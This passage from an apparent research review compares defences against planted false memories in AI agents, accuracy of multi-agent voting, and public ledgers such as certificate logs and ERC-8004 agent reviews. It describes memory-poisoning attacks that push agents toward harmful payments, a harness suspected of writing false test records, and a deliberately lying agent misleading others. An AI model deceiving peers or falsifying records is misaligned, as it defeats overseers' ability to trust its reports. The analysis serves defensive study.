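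The three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. This has little bearing on the 0% result, because the check overrides the model and would work the same way with any other. The models' age matters more for Rahman and Kim's claim that the danger grows as models improve, which they base on the difference between Llama and the two GPT models. Two of the other studies included newer models and found no such simple trend. In Louck's tests without a defence, the most blatant planted memories led Gemini 2.5 Flash to take a harmful action 68% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 10% of the time. In a small test by Ouyang and Hou, GPT-5.2 never attempted the harmful action.

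The ledger protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to the check. Entries never expire, so a source that the agent validated in March would still pass in June even if its contents had changed. Rahman and Kim recommend adding an expiry time or a repeat check. Their guarantee also requires a trustworthy runtime, the software that carries out actions and holds the key. An attacker who obtained the key or took over the runtime could write any entry. The method therefore wouldn't have exposed the false aider records, because the harness was their suspected source.

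### Following a memory back to its origin

A false payment detail in agent A's memory is harder to deal with, since it makes no claim about a safety step. Ouyang and Hou sign every memory, enter it in a Merkle tree, and record which earlier memories the agent was reading when it wrote the new one. Each memory gets a risk level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and each link gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, an estimate of how strongly the earlier memory influenced the later one. A new memory *c* takes the highest risk among the earlier memories *p* that influenced it enough:

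risk(*c*) = max { risk(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }.

Suppose A writes a summary from its owner's instructions (risk 0, weight 0.8) and a web page (risk 3, weight 0.6), and the threshold *τ* is 0.3. The summary then has risk 3. A can still use it to answer questions, but not to justify a payment.

In a scripted test with no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. Signatures failed on the other two because the agent had signed the harmful memory itself. MemLineage also allowed all four harmless workflows. The live tests were small. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and never with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. In a banking test with an agent that the researchers had deliberately made gullible, attacks succeeded in all six cases without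 a defence, all six with signatures, and none with MemLineage. One version of MemLineage replaced an untrusted account number with one from a trusted bill when it could, and completed the user's original task in four of the six cases, compared with two for the unprotected agent.

The estimates of influence are the weak part of this design. If A summarises a summary several times, and the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, the fifth link has a weight of about 0.22, below the threshold of 0.3. The fifth summary then no longer inherits the web page's risk, and by default MemLineage treats it as trusted. The same happens if the software fails to record a link. Ouyang and Hou offer stricter settings that close these gaps, but one of them blocks a legitimate reminder that the user wrote directly into memory.

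Louck avoids such estimates by using a monitoring program that labels each item by the channel it came through, such as the user, a trusted tool or the open web. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, however the agent rewrites it. The agent can act on an untrusted value only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. For example, A could pay into an account number it found on a web page if both the bank and the company's own supplier list confirmed the number.

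In tests on eight models, mostly from 2025, direct attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 84% of the time, and attacks that disguised where a memory came from succeeded 68% of the time. A defence modelled on MemLineage stopped every direct attack but let through 47% of the disguised ones. Louck's system stopped every attack of both kinds and approved every legitimate action that the unprotected agent could take. The comparison was not independent, because Louck also wrote the benchmark and the rival defences, and set the MemLineage-style defence to trust any memory whose ancestry was unclear. With the opposite setting, that defence did better against some disguised attacks but also blocked legitimate actions.

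This protection requires extra confirmations from users whenever too few trusted sources are available. The system controls only consequential actions, such as payments, so a false stock figure from a web page could still mislead A's owner if A repeated it in an answer.

### Why an outside writer works

Tamper evidence explains only part of these results. Louck removed one component at a time and found that the tamper-evident log, which only provides an audit trail, made no difference to how many attacks succeeded or how much useful work the agent did. Without the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Rahman and Kim found a case where tamper evidence did matter. A simplified version of their check, which didn't verify the chain, accepted a forged entry that an attacker had put into the ledger itself. It also accepted a genuine entry about a different subject, so an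 entry has to identify the exact event.

In each system that worked, trusted software records events as they pass through it, in a log the suspect can't write to. The relay logs a reply when it arrives, and the action software logs a confirmation when it happens. An attacker who wanted a genuine entry showing that the owner confirmed a purchase would have to get the owner to confirm it. A hash chain then reveals any later change to the entry. In the aider experiment, the harness was both the suspect and the only writer, so the chain protected false entries.

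The writers also have to be independent. In Louck's simulations, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one of the two required sources, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled both. Attacks succeeded just as often when the two sources shared an upstream supplier and the system counted them separately. Counting them as one source brought the rate back to zero, but this only works if the shared supplier is known.

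A second writer on agent A's connection could settle the dispute over the 150 units, because an order is a message that has to pass through the relay. But the relay couldn't show how many units are on the shelves, because it would log a false stock figure just as it logged the false test result. The nearest equivalent of the exit code would be a scanner at the loading gate that the warehouse doesn't control, installed before the goods moved. Without such a device, agents have to judge what happened from whatever evidence they can gather.

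## Experiments: whether several AI agents reach the truth from shared evidence

Suppose the ledger holds all the evidence available to agents A, B and C about Warehouse 7, including the stock entry, a delivery note and a photograph. Each agent reads it and decides whether the 400 units are there. If each is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 91% of the time, but votes among language models fall well short of that figure.

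### Three models with the same evidence

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 yes-or-no questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. The models were GPT-5 Nano (which the results tables call GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources published no later than one day after the settlement date. Each model read them and returned an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasons.

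In one arm of the experiment, the models answered separately and a program counted their votes, either equally or weighted by confidence. In the other arm, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning without knowing whose it was, and answered again.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| GPT alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Separate answers, equal votes | 82.93% |
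| Separate answers, votes weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat DeepSeek by only 12 questions. Kota calls this improvement significant but reports no statistical test, so the real gain may be close to zero.

Voting gained so little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

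Some of these errors came from gaps in the evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered no. In other cases, the models misread their sources. When asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, all three found figures that added up to about $825 billion. They still wrongly answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

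Giving agents identical evidence makes their answers easier to compare. If two agents disagree about the same file, they must have read it differently, and a person can check the disputed passage. But if the file lacks the decisive fact, adding more agents won't supply it, and their agreement makes the omission harder to notice.

### Why the debate did worse

The models changed only 88 of 3,567 individual answers after reading one another's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Kota attributes the debate's poor result to confident models that talked others out of correct answers, but this happened too rarely to explain a fall of about seven percentage points.

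Undoing those changes puts each model's accuracy before the debate at about 75% or 76%, compared with 81% or 82% for the same models in the other arm. The gap therefore existed before any model saw another's answer, possibly because the two arms used different prompts. The experiment is good evidence that this debate didn't help, but weak evidence that it made the models less accurate.

### What agreement is worth

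How much the three models agreed was more useful than the majority answer itself because it indicated how reliable that answer was. When all three separately gave the same answer, they were right 88.34% of the time. When they split, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time. Unanimous answers with high average confidence were right most often, at 97.87%, and covered 47% of the questions.

A buyer should expect somewhat less than 97.87% on new questions, because Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions used to test it. Checking for disagreement also misses many errors. All three models agreed on 114 of the 203 questions that the equal vote got wrong.

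The study used small or old models, so its results don't show how today's best models would perform. It also didn't test deliberately planted false sources. If a supplier slipped a forged delivery note into the shared file, it would reach all three agents at once and might lead them to the confident agreement that the method treats as safe. The models also had to answer yes or no, even when the sources didn't settle the question.

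### Disputed cases at UMA

Disputed questions are a harder test. For *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 Polymarket events that users had disputed and studied the 259 that had reached a final result through UMA. They asked five models with web access to settle each event under Polymarket's rules, using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

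| Model | Agreed with UMA's result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

These figures measure agreement with the token holders, whose votes are not always a reliable guide to the truth. One disputed market, with over $200 million in trades, was on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the token holders voted against calling that a suit. A model that disagreed would have been marked wrong for a defensible reading of the word. Large holders with bets of their own may also have swayed some votes. If UMA's results were right 95% of the time, a model that agreed with 89.6% of them could be right anywhere from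 84.6% to 94.6% of the time.

The scores may also be too high. The time limit was an instruction in the prompt, so a model could have come across later reports of the outcome. Wen and colleagues don't report how many disputes ended in "no", so it is hard to tell how well a program that always answered "no" would have done. It is safest to use such a model as a second opinion, which gives people a reason to look again when it disagrees with the vote.

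### Whether better models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the first broad study of whether models make the same mistakes, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from competing companies. It covered more than 350 models, and when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

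Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the measurement with recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known labels. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

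To express this loss, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would give an equally steady average. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For the three leading models this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, and it is also about 1.4 for the three models in Kota's study. The number measures how much random variation remains in the average, and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

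Some of the correlation may come from faulty labels. If the label on a pair is wrong, every judge that chooses correctly appears to make the same mistake. When judges are right 92% of the time, even a few bad labels could explain a sizeable part of the remaining 8%.

Mixing strong and weak models makes the group's errors less alike but can lower its accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

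A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Asking one model repeatedly does not solve this, because *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated runs of a model make nearly the same errors.

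### One liar among five agents

In these studies, every agent was trying to answer correctly. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one agent lies. They wrote 120 stories in which characters move an object, such as a turnip, between containers. Five agents each saw only some of the moves, but together they had seen enough to work out where the object ended up. All five agents in a run used the same model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5). The agents exchanged testimony and then held three rounds of discussion.

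One of the two agents that had seen the last move played the liar in half of the runs. At least three of the other four agents settled on the right place in 72.5% of the honest runs, but in only 14.2% of the runs with a liar. The other witness always told the truth, but the three agents that had not seen the move endorsed the liar's version far more often than the honest witness's.

False testimony continued to mislead the group after the agent that gave it had left. The other agents found the truth in about 31% of the stories when a GPT-5.5 agent testified falsely and then left, compared with 77.5% when it left without testifying. With three added observers who had no evidence of their own, a majority chose the false location 90% less often, but a majority also chose the correct one less often. The group was more often undecided, which is an improvement only if someone then checks.

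The models might do better if they thought for longer, since Yan and colleagues set their reasoning effort to low or none. Some of the failures were also reasonable. In 40 stories, the liar invented one more move at the end, and an honest witness who had already left the room couldn't refute it, so "unknown" was arguably the best answer.

A ledger could help agents follow the advice of Yan and colleagues to separate first-hand evidence from repetition. If every entry included the hash of the entry it relied on, a program could trace five reports of "400 units" back to one driver and count them once.

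### Groups that can't agree at all

Dishonest agents can also stop a group from reaching any decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50 that at least one of them had started with. Even with no dishonest agents, only 41.6% of the groups succeeded. Dishonest agents lowered the success rate further, mostly by causing groups to run out of time and seldom by getting them to accept an invalid number. With the larger of two models, just mentioning in the prompt that dishonest agents might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

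The bound of Pease and colleagues gives the conditions under which a suitable procedure exists, but it doesn't guarantee that agents in conversation will find one. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, supplied part of a procedure. Before each of 15 honest agents chose its next number, a program discarded the highest and lowest proposals, removing as many from each end as there were dishonest agents. With two dishonest agents and no filter, the honest agents agreed in 0% to 80% of trials, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed. With the filter, they agreed in every trial. The test favoured the filter because the dishonest agents had instructions to push towards the extremes. A dishonest agent that stayed within the range of honest proposals could evade it.

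Both experiments used small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, so current models may agree more readily, but agreement doesn't show that a claim is true. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups built from four of the eight small models it tested reliably reached confident agreement on false claims through discussion. For a purchasing decision, it is safer to have a fixed program combine the agents' answers than to let the agents talk until they agree.

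### Whether models weigh their sources

Agents could resist a liar if they gave more weight to reliable sources. Suppose two inspectors disagree about Warehouse 7, and the file shows that one has usually been right and the other usually wrong. An agent should lean towards the more reliable inspector, and switch sides if their track records are swapped.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran this test on 13 models, as part of a set of 500 scenarios. They asked each model which source had the better record, and separately which claim it supported. They also varied whether reports rested on independent evidence. The last two columns give the change in the model's choices, in percentage points:

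| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Nearly all of these models could tell which source was better, but they differed widely in whether they acted on that knowledge. GPT-6 Sol always followed the track record, so it hardly reacted to whether the reports were independent. GPT-5.4 did nearly the reverse. The table doesn't rank the models, because the scenarios have no single right answer. It shows that two purchasing agents could read the same ledger, agree on every fact about the sources, and still reach opposite conclusions.

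Better records alone may not fix this. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models a structured list of evidence records, which they call a ledger, and then added a written rule for weighing the records. In the two larger models, adding the rule to the list made choices depend more on track records, by 39 and 47 percentage points. The smallest model showed no comparable change. Firms that share a ledger should therefore also agree on how their agents will weigh its entries.

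Models can also fail to use what they know. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), a source in a workplace chat supported its estimate with a margin of error far too narrow for its sample size. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, almost always spotted the flaw when shown this claim alone. But when they had to combine four conflicting sources, this and similar impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

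Warnings helped only partly. A checklist naming the exact flaws reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the impossible statistics, but it also reduced reliance on valid ones by about half as much. Smaller models can be even easier to mislead. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found that two of them moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said that the source of the suggestion was never right.

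### Separate evidence, separate answers and a person

These results favour a different use of the ledger, in which the agents gather evidence separately, answer before seeing one another's answers, and pass disagreements to a person.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of separate evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast the outcomes of 375 Polymarket questions, using up to 30 documents per question. All three read the more relevant half of the documents, and each also got a private share of the rest. They answered separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and answered again.

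| Arrangement | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Partly private evidence, no discussion | 74.1% |
| Partly private evidence, one exchange of forecasts without reasons | 70.4% |
| Partly private evidence, one exchange of forecasts and reasons | 77.9% |
| All evidence shared, one exchange of forecasts and reasons | 75.7% |

Discussion can therefore help when agents have something new to tell one another. But private evidence beat shared evidence by only about eight questions, and a further round of discussion eliminated that advantage. The documents also came from one search, and nobody had planted lies among them, whereas in a case like the turnip stories, the private evidence might be false.

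At Warehouse 7, agent A could ask the delivery firm, B could examine the photographs, and C could query a camera at the gate. Each would enter a salted hash of its answer before any of them revealed an answer, as UMA's voters do. A program could then compare the answers and their sources.

People's time is the main cost. Li and colleagues spent about $12 on all 375 questions, or roughly three cents each, whereas ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour costs $5. If agents performed as Kota's models did, 1,000 entries would divide as follows:

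| What goes to a person | Accepted automatically | Wrong among those accepted | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 171 | $0 |
| Split votes | 823 | 96 | $885 |
| Split votes and unanimous answers with low confidence | 474 | 10 | $2,630 |

Moving from the second policy to the third costs $1,745 and keeps 86 wrong entries from passing automatically, at about $20 each. That is worth paying if a wrong entry costs a buyer $600, but not if the order is for a box of screws. The reviewer also has to look beyond the shared file, because a clerk who reread the ten sources on *Saturday Night Live* would have made the same mistake as the models. Checking elsewhere may take much longer than ten minutes if the reviewer has to call the warehouse.

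Firms can't easily save this money by picking out the difficult questions beforehand. When Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from a market's rules whether users would dispute it, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents therefore have to answer before a firm can tell which questions are difficult, and each separate search adds delay. Disagreements are also harder to settle when agents gather evidence separately, because the reviewer must find out whether they read different sources or interpreted the same source differently.

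No disagreement among the agents will flag the ten confident, unanimous errors for review. A firm could have a person check a random 5% of the automatically accepted entries, about 24 of 474. A sample that size would include at least one of the ten errors only about 40% of the time, so the firm would need many such samples to learn its true error rate.

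## Measurements of public ledgers in use

Some public ledgers already hold years of entries that outsiders can examine. Three of them differ in who can recognise a false entry and who has a reason to look for one:

| Ledger | Who can tell that an entry is false | Who has a reason to look |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency logs | The website's owner, who knows which certificates they ordered | The owner, because a false certificate helps somebody impersonate the site |
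| ERC-8004 reviews of AI agents | The reviewer and, usually, the agent under review | The agent, but only if the review is unfavourable |
| Polymarket results | Usually anyone who looks up the public evidence | People who would lose their bets |

### Website certificates

A website's certificate is a certificate authority's signed statement of which public key belongs to the site. Browsers trust many authorities, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created a false certificate for google.com, which somebody then used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which works in four steps:

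1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it, normally within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the promises to the certificate. Chrome has rejected new certificates without them since 2018.
4. Programs called monitors read every new entry and alert website owners to certificates that bear their names.

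The logs check that a certificate comes from an authority they recognise, but not that the website's owner asked for it. The owner has to check that, and needs no outside evidence to do so. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never ordered. Symantec, whose subsidiary had issued it, said employees had created it during a test. Later searches turned up many more improper certificates, and browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. In 2016, Facebook's monitor reported certificates for some of Facebook's subdomains within hours. A hosting contractor had ordered them without telling Facebook's security team.

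The 1.1.1.1 case went less well. Cloudflare runs a free service at that numerical address that looks up website addresses. Anyone who had a false certificate for it and controlled a victim's connection could pose as the service and read or alter encrypted look-ups. On 3 September 2025, someone reported on a public mailing list that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued such certificates without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare then counted twelve, issued between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Windows trusted Fina's certificates, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

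The certificates that prompted the message were about four months old. If Fina logged the oldest certificate involved at the time of issue, as authorities normally do, it had been public for about eighteen months before anyone raised the alarm. Cloudflare was well placed to notice, since it knew which certificates it had ordered and offers a monitoring service to its own customers. But its alerts did not work for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and it received too many alerts about genuine certificates for its staff to review them all.

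A ledger for purchasing agents could copy the part of this system that works. Agent A has a record of its own reservations at Warehouse 7, so it can watch the ledger for reservations that somebody else enters in its name. To avoid Cloudflare's problem, its software should compare each new entry with A's own orders and report only mismatches. This would not help with the stock figure, which A can't check against its own records.

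Nobody knows how many unauthorised certificates are still in the logs. An unauthorised certificate for a small shop that uses no monitor looks just like a genuine one, so the known cases come mainly from companies that monitored the logs and researchers who searched for such certificates.

### Registrations of AI agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard, is the largest experiment with public records for AI agents. It proposes three registries to help agents from different organisations deal with each other when they have no existing trust. One lists agents' identities, another collects reviews, and the third records independent checks of agents' work.

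For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the first two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The third registry was not yet running on any of these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
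| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Each registered agent gets a number, to which its owner can attach a link to a file describing the agent. Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 (7%) had a file that followed the standard's format and declared a service endpoint, an address where other programs can reach the agent. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no link, and fewer than 3% of the registration transactions created 48% of the agents, because an owner can register many at once. On BNB Smart Chain, most of the agents shared one description, which presented each as a trading agent with a reputation on the blockchain.

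An empty registration may be honest, since its owner may be reserving an identity for later. But owners who add a link after registering nearly always do so within a day, so most of the empty ones will probably stay empty. Even the 7% may overstate the share of working agents, because a file can declare a service that doesn't run. On 30 November 2026, the analytics site ASPERN tried to reach 2,088 computers that host agents, and only 279 answered successfully.

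### What a trustworthy score would need

A reviewer submits a number and up to two labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime". The registry stores these permanently, and withdrawing a review only marks it as withdrawn. The registry's only restriction on who may review is that an agent's registered owner and operators can't rate it. An owner can get round this by opening another account.

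Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average score must meet before anyone can trust it. They found that the registry meets none of them, and proposed a repair for each:

| Condition | Finding | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale | Under the label "review", some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100, while other labels held dollar revenues | Give every label a unit and a range, and define one overall rating |
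| A minority of bad ratings can't move the score arbitrarily | One extreme number can move any average | Use a median or trimmed mean, enforce the range, and limit each reviewer's influence |
| Each review reflects a real interaction that others can verify | At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task | Require a link to a payment or task, or at least count reviews with and without one separately |
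| Manipulation costs more than it can earn | A false review costs a few cents at most | Make reviewers risk a deposit, or weight reviews by the payments behind them |

The second condition fails because the registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

changes the average to *τ*. Suppose a delivery agent has nine ratings that average 80. Its owner, using a second account, can raise the average to 90 with one rating of 180. A competitor can bring it down to 0 with one rating of −720. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

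A ceiling of 100 would stop the single extreme rating, but the owner could still submit several ratings of 100. The number needed is *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*), rounded up, which is nine in this example. Nine reviews cost about 50 cents on Ethereum and less than three cents on Base. Most real agents would be easier to promote, because they have few reviews. The median agent on each blockchain needed just one extra rating of 100 to reach a target of 90.

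These sums are small, but so are the earnings of the agents being scored. Among agents on Base that had received payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, median earnings were $0.70 and mean earnings were $16.74. The median is still 259 times the cost of a false review, but it doesn't measure the profit from one, because a better score doesn't guarantee the agent more customers.

### How reviewers were flagged

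An account needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so someone has to fund it before it can post a review. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funder, then that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source and combined groups across the three blockchains. For example, if the same account first funded reviewer B on Ethereum and reviewer C on Base, B and C belong to one group.

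This method detects common funding, which can occur without fraud. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, so unrelated customers of the same exchange can share a first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but describe no such exclusion for exchanges. *AgentValve* (2026) restates the result more cautiously, calling the flagged reviewers participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

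The reviews that cite payments give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 reviews cited a payment, and 669 of them included a code that identifies a real transaction. But 713 of the 770 came from flagged reviewers, so at least 612 of the reviews linked to a real transaction did too. Nearly all the identified payments went to one marketplace's escrow account. The flagged reviewers may have been fake accounts that made real payments, or customers whose accounts the marketplace had funded. Xiong and colleagues could not tell which, because the escrow payments do not identify the agent they were for.

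Some groups do look automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all reviews on that chain. Of the scores they gave, 73% were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then never made another transaction. The flagging rule alone would not have caught this group, because it does not count smart contracts as funders. The method can therefore miss fake reviewers as well as flag honest ones.

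The percentages in the table could therefore be too high or too low. Even if every flagged reviewer were honest, the scores would be weak evidence, because 20 accounts with one funder do not provide 20 independent opinions. Similarly, five agents that read the same stock entry are relying on one source.

Among agents that had both flagged and other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base. This suggests that many of the accounts were producing activity in bulk rather than promoting particular agents. The flagged reviews on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion, since 81% of the rated agents that offered a service had received them, compared with 26% of all rated agents.

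### Whether the repairs would work

Xiong and colleagues also propose a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. For fake identities, they propose a default filter that would cap the influence of each group of accounts with a common funder and extend the ban on self-reviews to every account in the owner's funding group. They have not tested any of the repairs.

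Enforcing a scale and using a median would take little effort and would stop the crudest attacks. Requiring proof of payment would offer limited protection, because an owner can use a second account to pay its own agent, losing only the fees and gaining a genuine payment to back the review. Weighting reviews by payment volume has the same weakness. The cap on each funding group would give owners a reason to fund their accounts from separate sources, which takes more effort but is possible.

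*AgentValve* limits how much trust honest agents extend to any part of a network. Creating more identities there, or having them vouch for one another, does not raise the limit. If honest agents will risk $100 in total on agents connected to one owner, the owner gains nothing by creating a thousand more agents.

If reviewers lost a deposit for false reviews, someone would have to judge which reviews were false. When an agent pays a delivery agent and then writes that the goods arrived late, usually only the two of them know whether that is true. The delivery agent has a reason to contest a false complaint, and the registry lets anyone attach a response to a review. But the delivery agent has no reason to contest false praise, and competitors who want to contest it can't tell whether the praise is deserved. Certificate logs avoid this problem because a false certificate usually harms the person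 who can recognise it.

Truthful reviews may not keep agents honest either. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once, abandon its damaged identity and start again. Cheating is profitable if the immediate gain exceeds the value of the lost reputation plus the cost of starting over. Suppose the delivery agent expects to earn $1,000 under its present name and $700 under a new one, and a new identity costs $50. Cheating would lose it $350, so stealing a $400 shipment would be profitable. If it also had to forfeit a $100 deposit, it would lose $450, and the theft would no longer be profitable. The paper adds that deposits also make honest work more expensive, so they can affect how much effort an honest agent puts in.

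### Later data and the designers' response

The registries have since grown much larger. ASPERN had counted 2,358,039 registrations by about 1 December 2026, but it covers more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings ASPERN had read, and 92% of rated agents (217,859 of 236,802) had only one rater. Using the median rating does not protect an agent with one rater, because that rater decides the score.

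OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* studied Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations. The scores may therefore carry some information on Ethereum. However, OB-David does not treat the relationship as strictly causal, and active owners also have more reason to arrange favourable reviews.

The standard's designers had anticipated part of the criticism. They warn in the specification that averaging all reviews invites fake identities, and the summary function requires users to choose which reviewers to count. The designers expected others to build reputation services to make that choice. Xiong and colleagues reply that no such services for judging reviewers exist yet. They sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after hearing back, but they do not report whether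 the team accepted any of the repairs.

A proposed extension, ERC-8294, deals with the third registry instead. The Pocket Network Foundation and others submitted it in June 2026 (林, 2026, *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*). It would let a user have several validators check an agent's work and specify how many separate operators those validators must come from. This would guard against shared errors but not false reviews, and validators can check only work for which they have evidence.

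### How often people dispute Polymarket's results

Most Polymarket results are much easier to check than reviews of agents, and bettors have a reason to check them.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions from blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. People had proposed 159,447 results for these questions, and others had disputed 1,604 of the proposals, or about 1%. The dispute rate was 2.6% in one older version of Polymarket's software and 0.3% in the newest, which came into use in August 2025. UMA began restricting who could propose results in the same month, and the approved proposers may have made fewer mistakes, but Nechepurenko could not establish which questions the restriction applied to. The newer questions may also have been easier.

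Of the 1,604 disputes, 1,403 sent the question back for a new proposal, 198 led to a settlement, and three were still open at the end of November. The new proposal usually came within an hour. In total, 253 disputes were over one of these replacement proposals, a stage at which UMA's token holders can decide the outcome. The median time from such a dispute to settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the software. Undisputed results typically settled within ten minutes of the end of the challenge period.

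Timing was the most common problem. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of UMA's votes ended in "too early", 25% in "yes", 19% in "no" and 2% in "unknown". A proposal that comes too early may still name the right winner, so a dispute doesn't always mean that the proposer lied. The other votes don't show how often the challenger was right, because a final "yes" may confirm the disputed proposal.

Proposing results was far more concentrated than disputing them. In November 2025, one address made 45% of the proposals in the newest version of the software, and five addresses made 71%. The 64 disputes that month came from 39 addresses. This division of labour is reasonable if the disputers are independent of the main proposers, but we can't tell from addresses alone whether they are.

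### Disputes about meaning

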